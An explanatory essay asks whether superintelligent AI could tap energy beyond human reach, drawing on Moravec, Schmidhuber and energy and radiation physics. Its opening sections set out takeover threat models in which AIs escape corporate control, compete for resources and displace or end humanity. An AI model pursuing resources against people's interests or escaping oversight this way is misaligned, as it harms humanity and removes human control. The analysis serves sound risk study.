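# Could AI Systems Reach Energy That Humans Cannot? Machine Hardiness, Intelligence and Competition for Resources

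## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Since at least the early 1990s, a number of roboticists and computer scientists have argued that machines tougher and more intelligent than people could draw on energy in places where nobody can survive, above all in space. The argument rests on the different forms of energy that people and machines use. People need food, nearly all of which comes from a thin layer of soil, water and air on one planet. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on electricity, which can come from a dam, a reactor or a solar panel in orbit. Some of these writers conclude that the machines would then leave people alone, while others conclude that people would lose the energy they have now.

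### Energy, power, stocks and flows

Energy is the capacity to do work or produce heat, and it is measured in joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes roughly one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Ignoring losses, any kettle uses about 335,000 joules to bring a litre of water from room temperature to the boil, but a 2,000-watt kettle does it in a little under three minutes and a 1,000-watt kettle takes twice as long.

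An energy stock is a finite store, measured in joules, such as the petrol in a car's tank. An energy flow is a continuing supply, measured in watts, such as the sunlight on a roof panel. The difference matters when two parties want the same energy. If one party burns a barrel of oil, the other can't use it. Neither can exhaust sunlight, because it keeps arriving, but a collector put up by one party blocks the light that the other could have collected in its shadow.

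### The premises

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A chess program on an ordinary phone can already beat any human player at chess; a superintelligence would have that sort of lead in engineering, science and business strategy as well. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Machines tolerate conditions that kill people.
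2. Greater intelligence finds new ways to extract energy.
3. Most energy lies where people cannot live.
4. So machines could use more energy than people can.

The claim that machines can tolerate conditions lethal to humans is about materials. Metal and silicon don't need air, drinking water or a temperature near that of the human body. The claim about intelligence has a familiar precedent in uranium, whose nuclear energy people could not use until physicists in the twentieth century worked out how to split its atoms. However, intelligence cannot create energy; it can only raise the share of an existing supply that a machine manages to use. The claim about location mainly concerns the Sun, because nearly all of its light misses the Earth.

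These claims support one another. Hardiness would help a machine little if all the energy were in temperate places, and a machine can't use distant energy unless it is intelligent enough to build a collector. Together, the claims make a decent case that machines *could* use more energy than people, at least if the machines can also be built and repaired far from any human factory.

### Where the two conclusions part

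The four steps include no claim about what a machine would want, so predicting what happens to people requires an added premise about motives. Two more terms help state that premise.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If a man saves up for a train ticket to visit his daughter, seeing her is the final goal and the ticket is only a means to it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources. For example, a student who hopes to become a surgeon and one who hopes to open a bakery could both use ten thousand pounds. People disagree about whether the thesis holds for AI systems.

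The *separation argument* is that machines would use energy outside human reach and so leave people alone. It also depends on the premise that the energy people use is not worth taking for a machine with a far richer supply elsewhere. This might be true because the machine's goal requires only a limited amount of energy, as heating one house does, or because energy in space is easier for the machine to get than energy that people would defend.

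The *displacement argument* is the claim that machines would take the energy people depend on as well as the energy people cannot reach. It adds the premises that more energy serves almost any final goal, however much the machine already has, and that nothing in the machine's goals outweighs the gain from taking the human share. The argument does not require malice. It would apply to an AI that is indifferent to human survival, and might apply to one whose goals look kind. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on evolutionary pressures among AI systems, gives the example of a very powerful AI that aims to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings. Such a system could conclude that humans consume too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase the world's pleasure.

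Both conclusions are compatible with the physical premises. A farmer who clears a large new field may abandon the small plot beside the house or keep ploughing it, depending on how much grain the farmer wants and how much effort the small plot takes. Both conclusions could also hold at different times. Machines might leave people alone for a century and then stop doing so, which is close to what the best-known early writer on the subject came to expect.

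### Moravec: banishment and return

In an early essay, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines had already gone farther and seen more than people, and predicted that as machines grew smarter "space will be theirs". He also expected that as organisations of robots spread, less and less of their territory would lie undeveloped, and success would come to depend on finer use of the matter and room they already held.

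In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) argued that economic pressure would push robot industry into space. He expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040, and companies that need no human labour. These companies would have no reason to pay for sites near towns, so they would take cheaper land that people find too hot, too dry or too poisonous. People would keep the vote, live on taxes from the robot companies, and heavily tax large or dangerous plants on Earth. The companies would still need enormous research projects to keep ahead of one another, so they would move these into space, where the sunlit vacuum is lethal to organic life but benign for electronics. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material and energy to grow to almost any size. Moravec argued that earlier space probes, though hardy enough to reach space, had not done this because they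 carried out only prearranged tasks. More intelligent machines would be able to exploit what they found there.

In Moravec's version, people enforce the separation. He wanted something like a body of corporate law built into each company's motives, including a duty on law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws. Humans who wanted to turn themselves into something much greater would have to give up their legal standing and leave Earth, with a severance payment to get them started. He called the independent beings in space "Exes", short for ex-humans and ex-companies. An ex-company is left on its own when its parent firm fails. It pays no tax and meets no people, and its built-in laws lose force as it redesigns itself. Exes compete, and one that falls behind is likely to become raw material and energy for a rival. Moravec was reassured by the size of the galaxy, since a superintelligence could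 grow for a very long time before affecting it even slightly. He was still uneasy enough to suggest that the companies' police duties might have to include planetary defence.

*Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an interview by the science-fiction writer Charles Platt for *Wired*, includes Moravec's account of how people would lose control of factories in space. The factories pose no problem while parent companies control them and people control the parent companies. Then a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in orbit with nobody in charge. "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife," Moravec told Platt. Competition pushes the machines to be efficient, so they evolve quickly, turn all the local material into more machines, and run them on all the available solar energy. Moravec thought open war among them would be rare, because fighting wastes energy and leaves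 the pieces for a third party to eat. But the swarm grows denser and cleverer, and spreads towards Earth. Having developed without restraint, it outstrips the machines that stayed at home and eventually wants the planet for its own purposes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

Moravec did not mind this conclusion, that robots would displace humans. He regarded the robots as humanity's children. He supposed that they would take an interest in their origins and recreate human society in simulation, since doing so would use very little of their resources. This offers little comfort to readers who doubt that a simulated copy amounts to survival.

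The article and the interview both describe machines that use asteroids and sunlight, but in the interview crowding leads the machines to displace people. A machine that must outdo its neighbours now gains little from distant, unclaimed stars, so it competes for nearby matter and light, including Earth's. Taken literally, "all available solar energy" includes the light that now falls on fields and forests. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the assumption that machines compete intensely and that no agreement among them limits this competition. In 1993 Moravec himself had given a reason to doubt this assumption when he argued that immortal beings with long memories would benefit from a reputation for decency and would settle most conflicts by compromise. But machines could agree to share nearby resources among themselves without reserving any for people.

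In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to an online discussion list, Hal Finney (1997) compared Moravec with Hugo de Garis, who foresaw a struggle between "Cosmists", who favour building superintelligent machines, and "Terrans", who oppose it. On Finney's reading, de Garis expected the Cosmists to escape from an Earth under Terran control, while Moravec expected a temporary stability in which the AIs in space would leave the Earth alone.

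### Schmidhuber: going where the resources are

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has been much calmer. His laboratories developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition on Android phones. In a June 2017 speech to the AI for Good Global Summit, summarised in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that AIs would realise, as people did long ago, that most resources lie in space, beyond the "thin film of biosphere", and that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. He expected an AI civilisation to set its own goals and expand in ways that humans could not follow, since its members could travel by radio at the speed of light, without having to bring a body. He gives the premise about hardiness in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, where he describes space as hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately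 designed robots.

In December of the same year, Axios (2017) quoted him as saying that AIs would see little point in staying in "our bit of the biosphere" and would "march out to where the resources are". He estimated that they would take a couple of million years to colonise the Milky Way. In June he had estimated a few hundred thousand, which suggests that the figures are rough.

Most of this describes where the machines would go. An argument for separation also needs a reason to think that the machines that go will not also take what is here, and not all of Schmidhuber's reassurances give one. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says he is not worried at all and believes nobody else has reason to be, because the spread of intelligence through the galaxy would be a great step for the universe and people should be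 delighted to have a part in it. That is a reason to approve of the outcome, but someone could accept it and still expect humanity to die out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* criticises this attitude directly, arguing that those who hold it confuse evolution with progress and goodness. The paper adds that, even on their own cosmic terms, building AI more slowly would at worst lose a few colonised galaxies a year, whereas haste could ruin the whole future.

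In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he supplies the missing premise that superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians. He adds that people are smarter than ants but don't kill them for that reason, and ants remain abundant. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects machines to hunt people down simply because they are superior. It is a much weaker answer to the displacement argument, which doesn't depend on machines taking an interest in people. A builder who pours a foundation over an ants' nest destroys it without having to think about ants at all. Ants thrive as a group because people leave a lot of ground alone, and whether machines would leave a lot of the Earth alone is the point in dispute.

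Schmidhuber's calm is hard to reconcile with what he said in an email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. There he said that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist are doomed. He predicted that once somebody publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their systems many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the availability of physical resources will then, in his view, determine which goals help AIs multiply and dominate.

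This kind of selection works against separation. Even if nearly all AIs leave for the asteroid belt and beyond, any that stay to use the sunlight and minerals of an uncontested Earth will multiply there, however few they are at first. People are safe only if every AI able to take the Earth's energy either declines to do so or is stopped.

### Habitats and competitors

Zeljko Svedic, a software entrepreneur, compared what humans and silicon computers need from a habitat. People need breathable air, fresh water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Computers need electricity, spare parts and a way to shed heat. The moisture and oxygen that people need slowly corrode computers. Species that need different habitats have less to fight over, so the comparison supports the separation argument.

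How much a difference in habitat supports the argument depends on how many resources humans and machines can both use. Cows and solar panels have almost no requirements in common, yet a farmer with one sunny field must choose how much of it to give to each. People also need electricity, metals and flat land, and their crops need light. The difference in habitat therefore shows that machines could thrive elsewhere, but not that the Earth would be useless to them. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts that humans and AIs compete for land now but expects the competition to pass as AIs find better energy in space.

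Two papers on self-replicating machines in space show the same division. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) addresses why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in so large a galaxy. It describes a scenario in which a biological species sends out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and prepare them for life. The AI spreads by fast jumps followed by local diffusion, and so outpaces its makers by orders of magnitude. The paper assumes, without testing it, that the AI would not consider biological intelligences a significant competitor for resources, because they are scarce by comparison. This assumption also concerns an AI already spread among the stars, so it has little bearing on the years when the machines and their makers still share one planet. And an AI may have uses for a place even when its inhabitants are no competition.

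By contrast, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a superintelligence acting in the physical world could threaten humanity by competing for physical resources, and that people should therefore develop their own space technology within a short window. It recommends self-replicating machinery, which needs a capable AI to run it, and calls for that AI to be constrained so that it does no harm.

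This advice exposes a gap in the four-step argument. People can use energy from places where they cannot live, such as gas from under the North Sea. If machines in orbit work for human owners, people can use the power those machines collect, so the step from "people cannot live there" to "machines could use more than people can" fails. Moravec's off-world factories were harmless for this reason until their parent company went bankrupt. The argument needs machines that gather energy for their own purposes, which hardiness alone does not give them.

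## How much energy is there, and what limits its use?

Far more energy lies where people cannot live than where they can. Humanity's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Averaged over the year, that is about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about twenty trillion times as much, and less than half a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth.

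Even that small fraction is about nine thousand times as much energy as people use. Yet coal, oil and gas provide 86% of the world's energy, so the size of a source is a poor guide to how much of it anyone can use.

### The main sources

The table gives stocks in joules and flows in watts. Most of the sizes come from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) by Nachtrieb and Smith, who work at MIT's business school and the rocket company Blue Origin. The solar electricity figure comes from the International Energy Agency, as reported by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea in *Ηλιακή ενέργεια* (2026).

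| Source | Size | Present human use | What stops people using more | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, of which Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 3 × 10¹¹ W as solar electricity | Price of panels, grids and storage; other uses for the land | Cost |
| Heat flow from Earth's interior | 4.7 × 10¹³ W | Roughly 10¹⁰ W as electricity | The flow is thin and deep drilling is expensive | Cost, and some missing technology |
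| Uranium | 5.6 × 10²¹ J with today's reactors | 10¹² W as heat | Reactors are expensive and use little of the fuel's energy | Cost, part of which comes from human frailty |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ J | None for power | Nobody runs a fusion power station | Missing technology |
| Sunlight in orbit | 1,360 W for each square metre facing the Sun | Enough to run satellites | Launching and assembling large collectors | Cost |
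| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | Only the solar power listed above | No industry in space can build the collectors | Missing technology, with human frailty a lesser obstacle |

Output from solar panels on the ground rose by about 30% in 2025, and they now supply 8.7% of the world's electricity. Kearney, a consultancy that contributed to the Energy Institute review, warns that grids and storage are not growing as fast. The limits of the human body have little to do with any of this. A solar farm needs few people on site, so a workforce that could survive without water would hardly change its price.

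The heat rising from the Earth's interior totals only about two and a half times present human energy use. It is spread over the whole planet, so the patch under a tennis court delivers about 24 watts, enough for two or three LED bulbs. Geothermal power stations can produce more because they draw on heat that rock has stored over a very long time, usually faster than the flow from below replaces it.

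A joule of heat from warm rock can do less work than a joule of sunlight. Hermann (2006), in *Quantifying global exergy resources*, compares energy sources by their exergy, the amount of work they could in principle do. For heat, the maximum fraction that can become work is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of the source and T_C that of the surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). At most 32% of the heat from rock at 150°C can become work when the surroundings are at 15°C. For sunlight, which comes from a surface at about 5,500°C, the limit is above 90%. A more intelligent designer can get closer to these limits but cannot exceed them.

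Intelligence could make a much bigger difference with uranium. Nachtrieb and Smith count 10.7 million tonnes of it and assume that each tonne will yield as much energy as it does now. The stock would then last about 180 years at the present rate of use, but only nine years if it supplied all the energy humans use. Ordinary reactors mainly split uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. Breeder reactors also turn the rest into fuel, which could multiply the yield many times, but they have so far cost too much to spread widely. Uranium is also the only energy source on Earth for which human frailty clearly raises the cost, because reactors need thick shielding and elaborate safety systems to protect people from radiation.

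Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is by far the largest store of fuel on the planet. Every cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of it. It can release energy through fusion, the joining of light nuclei into heavier ones. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would meet present human energy demand for about 26 billion years. That is more than twenty million times the energy in all the coal, oil, gas and uranium they count, but it would match the Sun's output for only about half a day.

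Fusion power is not yet commercial. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but a power station would have to do far better, continuously and cheaply. The laboratory also used a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, which fuses more easily than deuterium alone. The figure for the oceans assumes reactors that run only on deuterium and also burn the by-products. If they left one by-product, helium-3, unburned, the total would fall by about 30%, which would still be enough for billions of years. Of the energy sources on Earth, fusion gives the strongest support to the claim that greater intelligence finds new energy.

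A panel in orbit that always faces the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre, four times the average at the top of the Earth's atmosphere, because half the planet is always dark and most of the rest meets the light at an angle. Clouds and air reduce the light further before it reaches the ground. Satellites have run on this sunlight for decades with nobody on board, so the price of putting collectors in orbit is what keeps people from using much more of it.

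The more solar collectors there are in space, the more energy they could gather, up to the Sun's entire output. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. It breaks no known law of physics, but nobody can launch that many panels from Earth. Building one would require factories in space that make panels out of asteroids or planets, and no such factory exists. These factories would be hard to staff with humans because humans need air.

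*Quantifying the Flow of Exergy and Carbon*, a 2011 survey, concludes that energy use is limited by environmental, economic and other constraints, not by a shortage of useful energy. The table supports this conclusion, and the weakness of the human body is not the main obstacle in any row. Hardiness would give machines a modest advantage on the ground and perhaps a large one in space, if they can build and repair things there.

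### The waste-heat limit

Anyone drawing on Earth's largest energy stores would reach the waste-heat limit long before the stores ran out. This limit on energy use exists because all energy used on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate away.

A laptop turns almost all its electricity into heat, and a moving car heats its brakes, its tyres and the air around it. Better efficiency lets a machine do more with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat, so *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) treats the problem as one of energy conservation rather than efficiency. The exceptions are energy stored for a very long time and energy that leaves the planet, for instance in a beam aimed at a spacecraft.

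The Earth's only important way of losing heat is by radiating it into space as infrared light. A river can carry heat away from a power station, and the oceans can absorb a great deal for a while, but neither removes it from the planet. At a steady temperature, the heat going out equals the heat coming in. If something adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates enough to restore the balance.

The size of the warming follows from the law that the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. To radiate 1% more, a body therefore needs to become only about a quarter of a percent hotter.

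The Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it back into space, leaving the planet to absorb 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Over a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is about 240 watts per square metre. If machines added 1% to this, or 2.4 watts per square metre, the Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin would rise by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7 kelvin (0.7°C). The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that the planet sheds an extra 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which gives a similar rise of 0.75°C.

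This is the warming before climate feedbacks, which are further changes caused by the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Melting ice exposes darker ground or sea, which absorbs more sunlight. The IPCC also counts changes in clouds and several other feedbacks, and their overall effect is to increase the warming. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, checked a simple formula of this kind against climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The agreement is decent for such a crude model, but heat spreads between regions, so the comparison is not a clean test of global feedbacks.

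Human waste heat is trivial at present. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. But 1% of absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 64 times present human energy use, and energy use would reach that level after only six doublings. World energy demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years. At that pace, six doublings would take about 175 years, though machines that built their own power stations might reach that level much faster.

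Because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, the next few are far worse. Balbi and Lingam collect several temperature thresholds from research on climate and ecology. Applying their formula to present human energy use gives these results, all before feedbacks:

| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of present human energy use | Warming | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
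| 1% | 6 | 0.7 K | Nearly as much extra heating as today's greenhouse gases |
| 9% | About 9 | 6 K | Global collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast |
| 18% | About 10 | 12 K | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 72% | About 12 | 42 K | Loss of much of the planet's liquid water |

Predictions of when the world will reach its limit for direct heating have a poor record. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner expected this to happen around 2050, because energy use in Western economies was then growing by about 7% a year. In 2025 world energy supply grew by 1.7%.

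Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. They calculate that it would arrive in 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year, but in 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. The shorter figure assumes that *all* human energy use starts growing at 15% now. They estimate that AI uses about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and starting from that smaller base adds roughly forty years. The projection also assumes that growth of this kind can continue for a century, which nothing in the history of energy suggests.

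The calculation shows that, at any growth rate, waste heat would stop growth long before the supply of deuterium did. The paper also simulates a world that uses up the oceans' deuterium by 2200, but the simulation leaves out climate. By the paper's own figures for waste heat, the oceans would have boiled decades before anyone finished extracting the fuel.

### Why fuels heat the planet more than sunlight does

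Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. All of it adds new heat to the planet, as does burning coal. The Earth absorbs about 70% of incoming sunlight with or without solar panels, so a panel in a desert that powers a city mostly moves heat from the desert to the city.

It does add some, because a dark panel absorbs light that paler ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat Q as

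Q = P × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s)

where P is the power collected, A is the share of light that the planet reflects, and A_s is the share that the panel reflects. With A at 0.3 and a perfectly black panel, Q comes to 30% of P. This is a best case, since the formula assumes that the panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful power. A panel that converts a fifth of the light needs five watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity, and up to 1.5 of those five watts would otherwise have gone back into space. A nuclear power station that converts a third of its heat adds three watts for each watt of electricity. So real panels have a smaller advantage than the formula suggests, although it grows over dark surfaces such as forest and open sea, which reflect much less than 30% to begin with.

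The sunlight that can be collected on Earth is limited too. Perfect black panels covering the whole planet would provide about nine thousand times present human energy use, or a little over thirteen doublings. They would also warm the Earth by about 27 degrees, before counting climate feedbacks, and leave no light for plants.

*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) points out that solar energy beamed to the surface from space would further heat the planet. Like fuel, it adds new heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Generating power in orbit for use on the ground therefore doesn't avoid the waste-heat limit, although it does avoid clouds and night. If a computer uses the power in orbit, its radiators can release nearly all the heat into space.

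### A heat sink that people and machines share

Even if machines and people used separate energy sources, as the separation argument proposes, the machines' waste heat could still harm people. Machines that ran entirely on deuterium from seawater, which few people would miss, would leave farmland, oil and sunlight to people. But if they used 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, they would warm the whole planet by 0.7 degrees before feedbacks, and the oceans hold enough deuterium to sustain that use for about 400 million years. If their energy use then doubled three times, the warming would exceed five degrees.

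Machines on Earth that burned a fuel people do not want would still release heat into the environment people live in. Human and machine energy use would both take up part of the same limited margin between today's temperature and the highest one people can live with. For energy used on Earth, where the heat ends up therefore matters at least as much as the energy's location and type, which the separation argument treats as decisive.

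Machines' hardiness makes the problem worse, because a rise of ten degrees could be catastrophic for people and their crops but only a minor problem for a well-built machine. Warmer surroundings make computers harder to cool and power stations less efficient, so machines would have some reason to avoid overheating the planet. But they would have no reason to stop at the temperature that suits humans unless their goals or the law required it.

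Balbi and Lingam discuss several ways around the limit. A shade in space or reflective particles in the air could block some sunlight to make room for the extra heat. To offset heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the shade would have to cut that sunlight by 1%, leaving less light for crops and solar panels. In principle, something powerful enough could move the Earth into a wider orbit. It would be more practical for a very large user to move energy-intensive work off the planet, where radiators can face cold, empty space and their total area can keep growing.

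This limit gives the separation argument some physical support. Anything that wanted to use even a thousandth of the Sun's output could not do so on a habitable Earth, and would have to go elsewhere whatever it thought of people. But the limit applies only to very large users. A machine economy fifty times the size of today's human economy could stay on Earth, though people would have to put up with the extra heat.

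### The Sun as a store of mass-energy

The discussion so far has treated the Sun only as a source of light. Some writers on superintelligence take seriously a more extreme proposal, which is to use the Sun itself as fuel and building material. By E = mc², its mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. The Sun will radiate only about 0.03% of that over the roughly five billion years of ordinary life it has left. On this view, a star that shines into empty space is using up fuel that somebody could save for later.

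The proposal is to draw gas off the Sun (star lifting), use the heavier elements for machinery, and fuse the hydrogen in reactors as needed. No practical method converts ordinary matter entirely into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7% of its mass into energy, and the Sun will fuse only a small part of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant. Machines that removed the hydrogen and fused nearly all of it could match the Sun's present output for more than ten times as long as the Sun has left.

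The Sun's gravity is so strong that pulling the whole star apart using only the energy of its own light would take tens of millions of years. Machines could do it faster by fusing some of the hydrogen they removed, since fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about three thousand times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off the Sun's surface. But they would then have to get rid of a huge amount of waste heat, and would need equipment that nobody has designed in detail.

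## Are machines hardier than people in the places where the energy is?

Individual machines are mostly hardier than people in these places. Computers and solar panels already work in orbit, where a person without a spacecraft or a suit would lose consciousness in about fifteen seconds. But the chips that survive the worst conditions are very simple, and no machine can yet make all its own spare parts.

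### Radiation

Radiation doses for people and chips are awkward to compare because different professions use different units. One gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Chip engineers often use the rad, which is a hundredth of a gray. Safety officials use the sievert, which adjusts the dose for the harm it does to living tissue. For gamma rays, one sievert equals one gray.

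A sudden radiation dose of about 4 grays kills roughly half of untreated people. During the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the yearly limit for workers at the plant was 250 millisieverts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation scare highlights perils of information* (2011). That equals 0.25 grays of gamma radiation.

Google's Project Suncatcher is a plan to run AI computers on solar-powered satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, exposed Google's ordinary data-centre AI chips to a proton beam. Their memory began to show irregularities at 20 grays. One chip took 150 grays, the most they tried, without permanent failure from the accumulated dose. They expect a chip in orbit behind about a centimetre of aluminium to absorb 1.5 grays a year, or 7.5 over a five-year mission. A person behind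 the same shielding would exceed the Fukushima limit within two months.

So the chip could survive in orbit, where sunlight is strong and constant. Its advantage over the human body is smaller than one might expect, though, because its memory starts to malfunction at about five times the radiation dose that kills people.

Radiation also causes errors long before it destroys anything, because a single particle can flip a bit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured about one silent error, meaning a wrong result with no warning, for every 0.17 grays, which in orbit would be about nine a year for each chip. They think this is probably acceptable for answering users' questions, where it would spoil about one answer in three million, but say the effect on training needs more study. Training an AI system can keep thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks. At nine errors a year for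 each chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a silent error about every six minutes.

Engineers can make chips that resist radiation much better than ordinary ones. However, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) proposes using hardened chips for the functions that must not fail and ordinary chips, backed up by duplicate calculations and error checks, for the rest. It still regards the reliability of the ordinary chips as uncertain.

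### Robots at Fukushima

Fukushima has a long record of how robots fare in radiation far beyond human limits, although nobody collects energy from its wrecked reactors. In February 2017 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent a cleaning robot into the vessel around reactor 2. The robot reached its maximum tolerance of 1,000 sieverts after two hours instead of the ten TEPCO had planned for (Associated Press, 2017).

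That explanation relied on a radiation estimate that turned out to be far too high. TEPCO had estimated 650 grays an hour from the specks that radiation made on the robot's video. TEPCO admitted in *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017) that its staff had lowered a brightness setting for an equipment check and never restored it, so they counted faint specks that they should have ignored. They had also calibrated the camera with the wrong radioactive element. The corrected figure was about 80 grays an hour. Two hours at that rate comes to 160 grays, less than a fifth of what the robot's designers said it could take. Either some part of the robot, perhaps the camera, was much weaker than the rating suggested, or something besides the total dose was to blame.

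Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, wants much tougher equipment for removing the melted fuel. It is aiming for cameras that withstand at least 100,000 grays, which some already do, and access machinery that withstands a million. The table shows how long a person or machine would take to accumulate each of these doses at 80 grays an hour.

| Dose | Grays | Time at 80 grays an hour |
|---|---|---|
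| Yearly limit for Fukushima workers in 2011 | 0.25 | 11 seconds |
| Kills about half of people without treatment | 4 | 3 minutes |
| Google's AI chip: memory irregularities begin | 20 | 15 minutes |
| Google's AI chip: highest dose tried | 150 | Just under 2 hours |
| Rated tolerance of the 2017 cleaning robot | 1,000 | 12.5 hours |
| Target for fuel-removal cameras | 100,000 | 52 days |
| Target for access machinery | 1,000,000 | 1.4 years |

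The comparison is approximate, because protons and gamma rays do not damage electronics in exactly the same way. Even so, it suggests that an AI chip's tolerance for radiation is much closer to a human's than to a purpose-built camera's.

The robots also faced problems other than radiation. A week after the cleaning robot failed, TEPCO sent in another one, shaped like a scorpion. One of its crawler belts got stuck about three metres short of the area it was meant to inspect, so the company cut the robot loose and left it there, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. The temperature around it was a mild 16.5°C.

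In September 2024 the cameras failed on a telescopic arm that was about to pick up a piece of melted fuel at Fukushima, in a place no person could enter. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) gives high radiation as a probable cause. It also describes the plan for workers wearing cotton gloves and three layers of rubber gloves to reach through a side hatch and replace the cameras by hand. They rehearsed on a full-size model. The company restarted the work in late October with new cameras, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024).

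The arm brought out 0.693 grams of debris that November, and a further attempt in April 2025 produced 0.187 grams, according to Japan's industry ministry, METI (2025). AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) reports that about 880 tonnes remain and that TEPCO has put off large-scale removal until at least 2037. In fifteen years, robots have therefore removed about a billionth of the material. In the latest attempt, a robotic arm entered the vessel on 2 October, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). TEPCO expects it to spend about half a year clearing obstacles and taking pictures before collecting several grams.

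Some of this slowness comes from caution, because a robot's mistake could spread contamination. But much of the difficulty comes from doing delicate work in a cramped, damaged place that nobody can enter to look around. Greater intelligence might help a good deal with that, but better radiation shielding would not solve it.

### Heat and pressure

People can survive in air hotter than their bodies only by sweating. At about 35°C and full humidity, sweat stops evaporating, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually die. Ordinary silicon chips can run at well over twice that temperature, but they become unreliable somewhere above 150°C, which already causes trouble for instruments in deep geothermal wells.

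The surface of Venus is about 460°C, and its atmospheric pressure is about 90 times Earth's. People can tolerate high pressure if they breathe the right gases, and in 1992 a French diver endured about 70 atmospheres in a test chamber. Heat is the bigger problem for both people and machines. The Soviet lander Venera 13 transmitted from the surface for 127 minutes in 1982 and its twin, Venera 14, for 57, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest time survived on Venus by a spacecraft*. Venera 13's designers had expected it to last about half an hour.

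These landers carried conventional electronics inside heavy protective vessels. NASA explains that such vessels last only a few hours on Venus. Insulation slows heat but cannot stop it, and hot gas surrounds the lander, so it has nowhere colder to send the heat that leaks in or the heat its electronics produce.

NASA engineers have tried to do without the protective vessel by making chips from silicon carbide, a much more heat-resistant material. The NASA paper *Integrated Circuits to Enable Exploration of the Harshest Environments* describes a memory chip that was still working after a year and a half in an oven at 500°C. Other chips ran for 60 days in a chamber that reproduced the heat, pressure and corrosive gases of Venus, and were still working when the test had to end because someone else had booked the chamber.

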